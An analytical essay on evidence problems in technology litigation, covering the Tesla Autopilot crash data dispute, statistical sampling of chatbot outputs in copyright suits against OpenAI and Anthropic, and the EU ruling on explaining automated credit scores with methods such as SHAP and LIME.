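Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol was the first to look for the data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his written request. In June 2019 he took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching on the computer was risky because doing so starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that can overwrite unlinked files.

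The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They also hired a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data.

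According to greentheonly, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected that this could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything in a memory chip, including the space marked as free. In October 2024 he opened the copy on his laptop and within minutes found the unlinked data and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

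The jury never heard from greentheonly. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer hired by the plaintiffs, testified about the data instead, so Tesla could not cross-examine the man who had found it. This mattered little because Tesla had its own copy and did not claim the recovered one was false. If the server copy really had disappeared, the plaintiffs would have needed a witness who could defend the recovery method.

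### Two accounts of the missing data

Tesla said it had searched both indexes, found no entry for the car's computer or the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. It later admitted that the data had been on its servers from the start. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because the data showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

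The plaintiffs believed that Tesla had indexed the file properly and that someone had later tried to delete it. They also accused Tesla of steering the police away from the snapshot and of trying to overwrite the copy in the car. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. But either a deletion or an indexing fault could explain a failed search.

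The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She required proof, before imposing penalties that severe, that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that the plaintiffs' case had been damaged and that a lesser penalty would be inadequate. In April 2025 she found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything, and called its failure negligent. She found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, since they had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video.

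The ruling follows from the high standard of proof for such penalties, but it gives companies little reason to search harder. The plaintiffs' case was unharmed only because they had found the file themselves. If they hadn't, Tesla would probably have paid nothing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge could have told jurors to presume the file was unfavourable to Tesla only if it had been lost for good and Tesla had intended to keep it from the plaintiffs.

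Jurors still heard a lot about the missing data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complains that three witnesses testified about nothing else. Bloom ruled during the trial that the topic was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Jurors could judge Tesla's motives for themselves, but the way a company handled a file after a crash is weak evidence about the design of a car it had already sold, and hearing about it may have angered jurors enough to raise the award.

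In October 2025 a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in a different fatal-crash suit for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents, and then producing them in a form that was "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*). Electrek reported that Tesla delivered about 123,000 pages late, four days before a hearing. Some later coverage misattributes this ruling to Bloom, who made no finding of wilful misconduct.

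### A format that few outsiders can read

The plaintiffs could test Tesla's account only because the police had kept the computers, the unlinked data had survived a power-up in 2019, and someone outside Tesla had taught himself to read it. Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

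A readable copy also has to be authentic and understandable. Moore recovered the snapshot's checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two copies with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, so anyone can use it to compare the car's copy with the server's. The checksum does not show what the file's entries mean. According to Tesla, a magistrate judge told the company in March 2024 to supply a glossary with its log data. Without a glossary, an outside expert may have to guess whether a field records what a sensor measured, what the software inferred or what the car was about to do.

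US regulations already require carmakers that install event data recorders to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available. These recorders store a few seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking. The rule does not cover the camera images and detections in a snapshot. Extending it to them would let the police read a snapshot without asking the manufacturer, whose own conduct may be under investigation.

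### What the reconstructed video shows

Greentheonly used the recovered data to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the car planning a path through the parked Tahoe.

Smith told jurors that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both may be right, since the same crash can involve a careless driver and an inadequate warning system.

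The distances mean more when converted into time. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second.

| Point on the approach | Distance from the crash | Time left at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the junction, as McGee described it | at least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Maximum range of the collision warning, in the owner's manual | 525 feet | 5.8 seconds |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
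| Video shows a vehicle detected | about 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | about 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

A car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 136 feet before braking. A warning at 170 feet would therefore have come too late for McGee to stop, although automatic braking could have made the impact much less severe. A warning at 350 feet might have prevented the crash. But a radar echo shows only that something is there, and the software must still determine whether it is a parked car or a road sign.

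A box marked "pedestrian" in the video is a label that the software assigned to part of an image, so The Washington Post's description of the video as showing "exactly what the Tesla saw" is misleading. Such software typically gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. In an invented example, a shape scores 0.6. A video that displays everything above 0.5 will show a pedestrian, but a braking system that requires 0.9 in several consecutive frames will not brake. A box alone therefore cannot establish that the car should have braked. Unless the video displays the scores and thresholds, jurors cannot tell a confident detection from a doubtful one.

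Tesla argued that the detection could not have triggered the brakes. It said the label came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. The emergency braking system reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was parked sideways beyond the end of the road. Tesla said that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused dangerous stops for obstacles that weren't there.

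The worry about false alarms is legitimate, but settling it would take a test of how often the same software reports a pedestrian where there is none, not just a video of one crash. The claim about shadow mode is hard for an outsider to check because it depends on how Tesla's programs were connected in 2019. A court would need the design documents for that version of the software as well as the snapshot.

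Moore acknowledged that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have engaged. The jury could have found Tesla liable without accepting the criticism of the brakes, because the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored drivers better. The verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jury.

### The rulings on expert testimony

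Moore's opinion on driver monitoring rested partly on the car's logs. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often restarted Autopilot by pulling over and putting the car in park. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been unavailable or because McGee would have been more careful.

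Tesla objected that this was speculation. Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers respond to suspensions consisted of conversations with Tesla owners, and he had no names, dates or notes from them. In June 2025 Bloom agreed that this was not much of a study but admitted the opinion, treating the conversations as part of Moore's professional experience. She noted that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension. She also admitted his opinion that Autopilot should not have worked on roads it wasn't designed for, but found that some of his other opinions lacked a reliable method.

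The logs are good evidence that McGee often ignored warnings, and Tesla could check every entry. They are weaker evidence that Autopilot made him less attentive, because they contain no comparable count for the times he drove without it. The conversations should have carried very little weight, because nobody could trace the owners or find out what they had said. Tesla had a reasonable argument for excluding them, since Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether an expert's data are sufficient.

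Bloom also partly granted the plaintiffs' request to exclude the work of Ryan Harrington, an expert for Tesla who had run crash tests in three phases. Tesla said only the third phase was meant to recreate the crash. The plaintiffs argued that the test conditions were too different from those on the night of the crash.

### Evidence of other crashes

The plaintiffs wanted to show that Tesla knew of earlier Autopilot crashes. Such evidence normally has to involve substantially similar circumstances, because jurors may treat a list of accidents as proof of a defect. By Tesla's account, Bloom's rulings covered three groups:

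| Crashes | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Three recent crashes | Admitted over Tesla's objection |
| Eight that Tesla had acknowledged in its pre-trial answers | First excluded, then admitted as established facts, although the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar |
| Crashes mentioned in a report by the federal road safety regulator | First excluded, then admitted under a looser test, only to show that Tesla knew of them |

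Bloom told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused any of these crashes or that the circumstances were similar, which is a difficult instruction to follow. A count of crashes also does not show how often Autopilot fails. Measuring that would require the number of miles driven with it and a comparison with similar driving without it. The eight acknowledged crashes show that Tesla knew some drivers stopped paying attention while using Autopilot, but not that those drivers would have been safer without it.

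### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in support of Tesla on 9 July 2026. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. As an alternative, they asked it to cut punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. That would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, and the total award to about $170 million.

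The Washington Legal Foundation and a coalition of business groups each filed a brief for Tesla the same day. NetChoice, a technology trade association in the coalition, says the award holds a 2019 car to later industry standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), another member, lists the appeal as pending. If the Eleventh Circuit decides that the jury should not have heard about the missing data or the other crashes, it could order a new trial without deciding whether Autopilot was defective.

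## Sampling chatbot outputs in copyright suits

The file recovered in *Benavides* recorded what one car's software did before one crash. A saved chatbot conversation similarly records one exchange, but it reveals little about what the chatbot usually does, because the same question can get a different answer a minute later. This matters in copyright suits, where owners allege that chatbots reproduce their articles and song lyrics, and AI companies answer that such outputs are rare or that the owners' lawyers provoked them.

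### Why one output proves little

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, partly at random. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) describes the settings that control this choice in its *GEMA v. OpenAI* judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). In ordinary sampling, the software picks a token with a probability of 0.9 about 90% of the time. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely one. The random picks use numbers generated from a value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

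The output also depends on the prompt, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. The provider may also change or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, five months before the Munich court heard a case about what GPT-4 had produced. OpenAI also told the court that it repeatedly adjusts a model's weights after the main training. Anyone trying to replay an AI agent's actions after an incident faces the same difficulties.

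A claim about a chatbot's behaviour is a claim about how often a particular version, with particular settings, gives a certain kind of output to a certain kind of prompt. Sampling can estimate that rate, but a sample can easily miss rare outputs.

Suppose an investigator draws 3,000 outputs at random and finds no copied lyrics. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The investigator can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 copies in a million conversations. When a sample contains no cases, 3 divided by the sample size closely approximates this upper limit, so ruling out rates above 0.006% would take about 50,000 outputs with no copied lyrics.

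The limit applies only to outputs like those in the sample. If all 3,000 were answers to one prompt, the limit would not apply to other prompts or to next month's version of the model.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word. In a motion two months later, OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times replied that it had only given the model the opening words or sentences of its articles.

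OpenAI's objection is much stronger against some conclusions than others. A model that continues a long article word for word has almost certainly stored it, however many attempts that took. But if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the examples would greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary reader gets a copied article.

Real users' conversations with ChatGPT avoid this problem, because no lawyer chose the prompts. The Times first asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

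OpenAI objected that this would expose the private conversations of millions of people uninvolved in the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the company said the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyright. That percentage doesn't settle the matter, because 0.01% of 20 million is still 2,000 conversations. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, and 0.01% of every 10 billion would be a million.

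Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang had found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Wang also reasoned that conversations without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which in US law permits some unlicensed copying.

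The unrelated conversations are also needed to calculate the rate of copying, which depends on how many conversations contained none. If OpenAI had handed over only the results of its own search, the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search missed.

The privacy objection still deserves weight because removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation. People describe their jobs, families and illnesses in detail. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, replied that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it does not help the users whose conversations the company had already stored.

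As a compromise, OpenAI could have produced everything its search found, plus a random 300,000 of the remaining conversations. If none of those 300,000 contained copied articles, the search would probably have missed no more than about 200 conversations that did, out of the full 20 million. The plaintiffs could then have checked the search while seeing less than 2% of the unrelated conversations.

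The January 2026 ruling decided what OpenAI had to hand over, but not whether it had infringed any copyright or whether fair use protected it. The proceeding combines 16 lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### How large a sample the music publishers needed

Concord and other music publishers allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reproduces their lyrics. In March 2025 the court ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample from hundreds of millions of records of prompts and outputs. That phrase alone does not determine the right sample size, which depends on how rare the relevant records are and how precise the estimate has to be.

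In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Sampling Protocol to Address Publishers’ RFPs 50-51* (2025), Anthropic offered a sample of 1 million records and the publishers wanted 24.5 million. Both sides calculated their sample size using a 95% confidence level and Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of records were relevant. But Anthropic accepted a relative margin of error (the uncertainty as a share of the estimate) of 25%, while the publishers wanted 5%.

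A 25% relative margin of error means 25% of the estimate, not 25 percentage points. If the estimate is 0.006%, the range runs from 0.0045% to 0.0075%. At 95% confidence, the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant records in the sample.

| Sample | Relevant records expected at 0.006% | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic's proposal) | 60 | 25% |
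| 5 million (the court's order) | 300 | 11% |
| 24.5 million (the publishers' proposal) | 1,470 | 5% |

Precision depends mainly on the number of relevant records in the sample, so Anthropic was right that a sample of 1 million records is not too small just because it is a tiny fraction of the total. Anthropic also pointed out that the publishers were now treating requests for lyrics as extraordinarily rare, although they had said in their complaint that such requests were common.

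The publishers reasonably replied that the records contained many kinds of relevant prompt, some much rarer than others. If one kind made up a hundredth of the relevant records, a sample of 1 million would be more likely than not to contain none of it. The publishers also wanted to find searches that one of Anthropic's founders had made for their lyrics, but that example does not support a larger random sample. If the full set held 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular record. A targeted search of the founder's account would work far better.

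How the parties draw the sample matters as much as its size. Anthropic wanted every interaction to have an equal chance of selection and warned against choosing periods by hand. One of its reasons was that the publishers' investigators had been using Claude around the time the publishers sued. A sample weighted towards those weeks could count the investigators' test prompts as ordinary use.

Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supplied the statistical evidence for its proposal. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, she cited an article to back her statement that peer-reviewed work extensively supports a 25% margin. The publishers' lawyers told the judge that the citation was fake. A lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), explained that the article was real. The lawyer had given Claude a link to it and asked for a formatted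 citation, and Claude had returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed this and the wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused the publishers' request to question Chen, but said there was "a world of a difference" between a missed citation and one that AI had invented (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 she struck part of Chen's declaration, writing that the error undermined the credibility of the whole document, and ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025)).

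The false title and authors don't affect the sample-size formula, and anyone who followed the link could have found the mistake. The publishers' other complaint was more important. According to Concord Music (2025), the real article mentions margins between 10% and 50%. At a prevalence of 0.006%, a 50% margin needs about 256,000 records and a 10% margin needs about 6.4 million. The article could therefore justify samples a quarter the size of Anthropic's proposal or six times as large. The right margin depends on what the court needs to decide, so no article can set it.

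The parties also argued over the publishers' tests. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the publishers handed over nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs relied on in their pleadings, but withheld the unused ones as privileged. Lawyers have a legitimate interest in keeping their investigations private. But 5,000 examples might come from 6,000 attempts or from 600,000, and without the failed attempts nobody can tell whether Claude produced lyrics most of the time or less than 1% of the time.

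The May 2025 order decided only how much Anthropic had to produce, not how often Claude had reproduced lyrics or whether Anthropic was liable.

### Simple prompts and nine German songs

GEMA, the society that manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Männer". OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA wanted to prove that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised them, meaning that the text could still be recovered from the trained models.

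Its lawyers typed short requests in German, asking for a song's lyrics, its chorus, or its first or second verse. They compared the answers with the originals and gave the court screenshots. Some of the tests used custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off, so the model could not look up the lyrics.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying the prompts repeatedly. The lawyers had also set up the custom versions as "experts in song lyrics" that knew every song and could reproduce it correctly. OpenAI added that the answers varied and nearly all contained invented text.

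OpenAI gave the court a thirteen-part riddle to show how easily a user can steer a chatbot. The riddle asked for one word at a time, such as the answer to a sum or a goalkeeper's surname, and the assembled answers formed lines from two of the songs. The demonstration weakened OpenAI's argument because the riddle supplied the lyrics piece by piece, whereas GEMA's prompts gave only the title. In November 2025 the court found that the models had memorised all nine lyrics, and that texts that long and complex could not have appeared by chance.

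The court's reasoning is convincing for the songs ChatGPT reproduced at length. Telling a model that it is an expert may make it more likely to answer, but it can't supply words the model doesn't have. Repeated attempts don't explain a long match either, though they matter more for a short one. For "Männer", the court relied on four lines totalling fifteen words, which appeared alongside invented text. GEMA submitted further outputs for every song, but a count of all its attempts would have made the evidence easier to test.

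The judgment is not final. An appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music-press report. That day, the regional court that issued the judgment ruled largely for GEMA in a separate case against the AI music company Suno. That decision was also open to appeal.

### Calculating the probability instead of sampling

Someone with access to a model's token probabilities can measure memorisation without sampling at all. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Their method works as follows:

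1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the book, and use the first 50 as the prompt.
2. Read off the probability that the model gives to each of the next 50 tokens in the real text.
3. Multiply these 50 numbers. The product is the extraction probability, the chance that the model will continue the passage exactly.
4. Move ten characters forward and repeat to the end of the book. For *The Great Gatsby* this makes about 27,000 passages.

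The product of the token probabilities is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. If a passage were right at that threshold, someone who sampled 3,000 continuations would still have a 5% chance of never seeing it, whereas calculating its probability would identify it in a single pass.

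A validation study applied the method to books published after the models' training had ended, which the models could not have memorised. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. For one novel, the highest probability was about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A passage is therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold by chance rather than through memorisation, though the model may have memorised a famous quotation from a source other than the book.

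The results differed greatly between books and between models. The table shows the share of each book's text in passages at or above a given extraction probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
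| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers got it to write out a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book by giving it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and using a method that searches for the most probable text. They intervened only to supply chapter headings when the model would otherwise have stopped.

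An average hides such cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection of pirated books used in its training. A company could cite that figure to call memorisation rare while Orwell's publisher replied that the model contains the whole novel, and both would be telling the truth. Variation between books also makes these claims hard to try as a class action, because proof about one author's book may not hold for another's. For example, the models had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

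Even with this method, the result depends on the length of the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low result may therefore mean only that the prompts were too short.

The method also has limits as evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. Cooper and colleagues tested models that continue a text, not chatbots, which companies train further and often equip with filters. Normally, only the company can run the full calculation on a closed model. A court could order the company to run it on passages the copyright owner chooses, which would reveal far less about other people than disclosing 20 million conversations.

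### What a model can produce and what users receive

A high extraction probability proves that a model can reproduce a passage, but not that anyone has received it. The number of copies that reach users also depends on how many people send a prompt that could produce one. A model that continues a passage half the time gives no user a copy if nobody types the words before it, while a 0.1% probability produces about 1,000 copies if a million people send the prompt. Cooper and colleagues accept that nobody would realistically copy a book with their 50-token method, since they would already need half of the text.

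The proof a party needs depends on the legal question. The Munich court held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public because people could retrieve them, whether or not anyone did. To establish this, GEMA needed to prove only that the models could reproduce the lyrics. But the court also ordered OpenAI to disclose the number and extent of its infringements so that GEMA could calculate damages, which requires evidence of what users received. In the American cases, how often users receive copied material may matter for liability too, because fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original.

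The effort needed to get a chatbot to produce a copy can also affect who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer stronger when simple prompts produce a copy, and weaker when a plaintiff's lawyer runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one. A court can judge that effort only if it sees every attempt.

User logs show what people received, but they may miss memorised text that nobody in the sample requested or that a filter blocked at the time. They can also miss rare copies. If 20 million random conversations contained no copied article, about 1,500 conversations in every 10 billion could still contain one.

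## Explaining one credit score in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

Someone turned down by an automated system usually wants to know why it rejected them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that explanation must contain.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The customer appears only as CK in the Court of Justice's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

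### Years of asking for reasons

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

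CK challenged that decision too. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

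CK would need both the formula and her own values. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* treats these as separate kinds of disclosure because the formula describes how the agency scores everyone, while the values describe one person. The intervals show which differences in a person's data affect the score. If everyone aged 25 to 34 received the same value, recording a 30-year-old as 28 would not change the score.

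The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. CK could then have checked whether the agency really used the rule it described. There was reason to doubt this, because the score the agency had shown her indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

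### What the Court of Justice required

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the GDPR allows such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice connected the two, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data.

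Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. If the Vienna court confirmed that the agency had produced two conflicting assessments, the agency would have to explain the difference.

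The Court of Justice was right that a formula alone would not help most applicants, but an expert may need the formula to check the explanation. An applicant can understand "your short credit history counted against you" but be unable to check whether it is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to check that her personal data were correct, but did not adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to recalculate her score.

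Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

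This procedure would let an official check the agency's formula against other customers' scores without showing CK the formula or the scores. But the check is limited by the official's technical skill, and CK's own expert might not see any of the material. In the TrueAllele case, New Jersey's appeal court instead favoured giving the defence's expert access to the code under a protective order. The Court of Justice allows European judges to do something similar by disclosing some or all of the material to the other side.

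### Dividing a score with SHAP

If a score comes from a simple table of points, the company can read the explanation directly from the table. Other scoring models combine dozens or hundreds of factors in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so their owners may use an explanation method. SHAP, one of the best known, treats the factors as players in a team and divides the result among them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

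Suppose a model uses only income and payment history:

| Information about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Payment history only | 70 |
| Both | 90 |

Income's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Income adds 10 points if it comes first, raising the score from 50 to 60, and 20 points if it comes second, raising it from 70 to 90. SHAP takes the average, 15. Payment history adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its average is 25. The two contributions add up to 40, the difference between 50 and 90. With twenty factors there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software often estimates the averages from a sample of orders.

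SHAP attributes 15 points to income, but without the information about income, the applicant's score would fall by 20, from 90 to 70. The figures differ because the two factors together earn 10 points that neither earns alone, and SHAP splits those points equally between them. SHAP divides the score fairly, but it does not show how much different data would have changed the result, which is what the Court had suggested telling people.

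SHAP also needs a baseline. Most models cannot run with the income field left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people, known as the reference dataset. In the example, 50 is the score of someone with a lower income and a worse payment history. A company could also compare the applicant with people who share one of her characteristics:

| People used for comparison | Their score | Points for income | Points for payment history | Applicant's score |
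|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income, worse history | 50 | 15 | 25 | 90 |
| Lower income, same history | 70 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Same income, worse history | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |

The applicant and the model are the same in every row. In the second row, payment history gets no points because swapping her history for an identical one changes nothing. A lender could hide a factor this way. If it compared applicants only with people from their own district, the district would always get zero points, however heavily the model relied on it.

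*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the same problem with an artificial dataset of two groups. Changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one factor to the other. A SHAP explanation therefore means little unless it comes with the reference data and the reason for choosing them.

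### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that is meant to be accurate only for people similar to the applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

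The result depends on how close a copy must be to the applicant's data for LIME to use it. Suppose a score jumps by 20 points at an income of €2,000 a month, and the applicant earns €1,500. Income will appear irrelevant if LIME uses only copies within €200 of her income, but important if it uses copies up to €1,000 away.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". This is close to what the Court suggested. Anyone who can run the model can easily test such an explanation by entering the changed data and checking the result.

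The weakness of counterfactuals is that there are usually many to choose from. In the SHAP example, an applicant who scores 50 and needs 60 could get there with either a higher income or a better payment history, and the lender can mention whichever it prefers. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with twenty factors. A lender can give a correct counterfactual and still leave out the one that would help the applicant's case.

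### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor in favor of refusal and another showed it as a factor against.

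The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants and the risk level that the COMPAS software had assigned them. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has more factors.

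Some pairs of methods did agree consistently, and LIME and SHAP gave very similar results on images. But one of the measures used for the COMPAS data is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it counted how many factors appeared in both methods' top five, and any two lists of five chosen from seven factors must share at least three.

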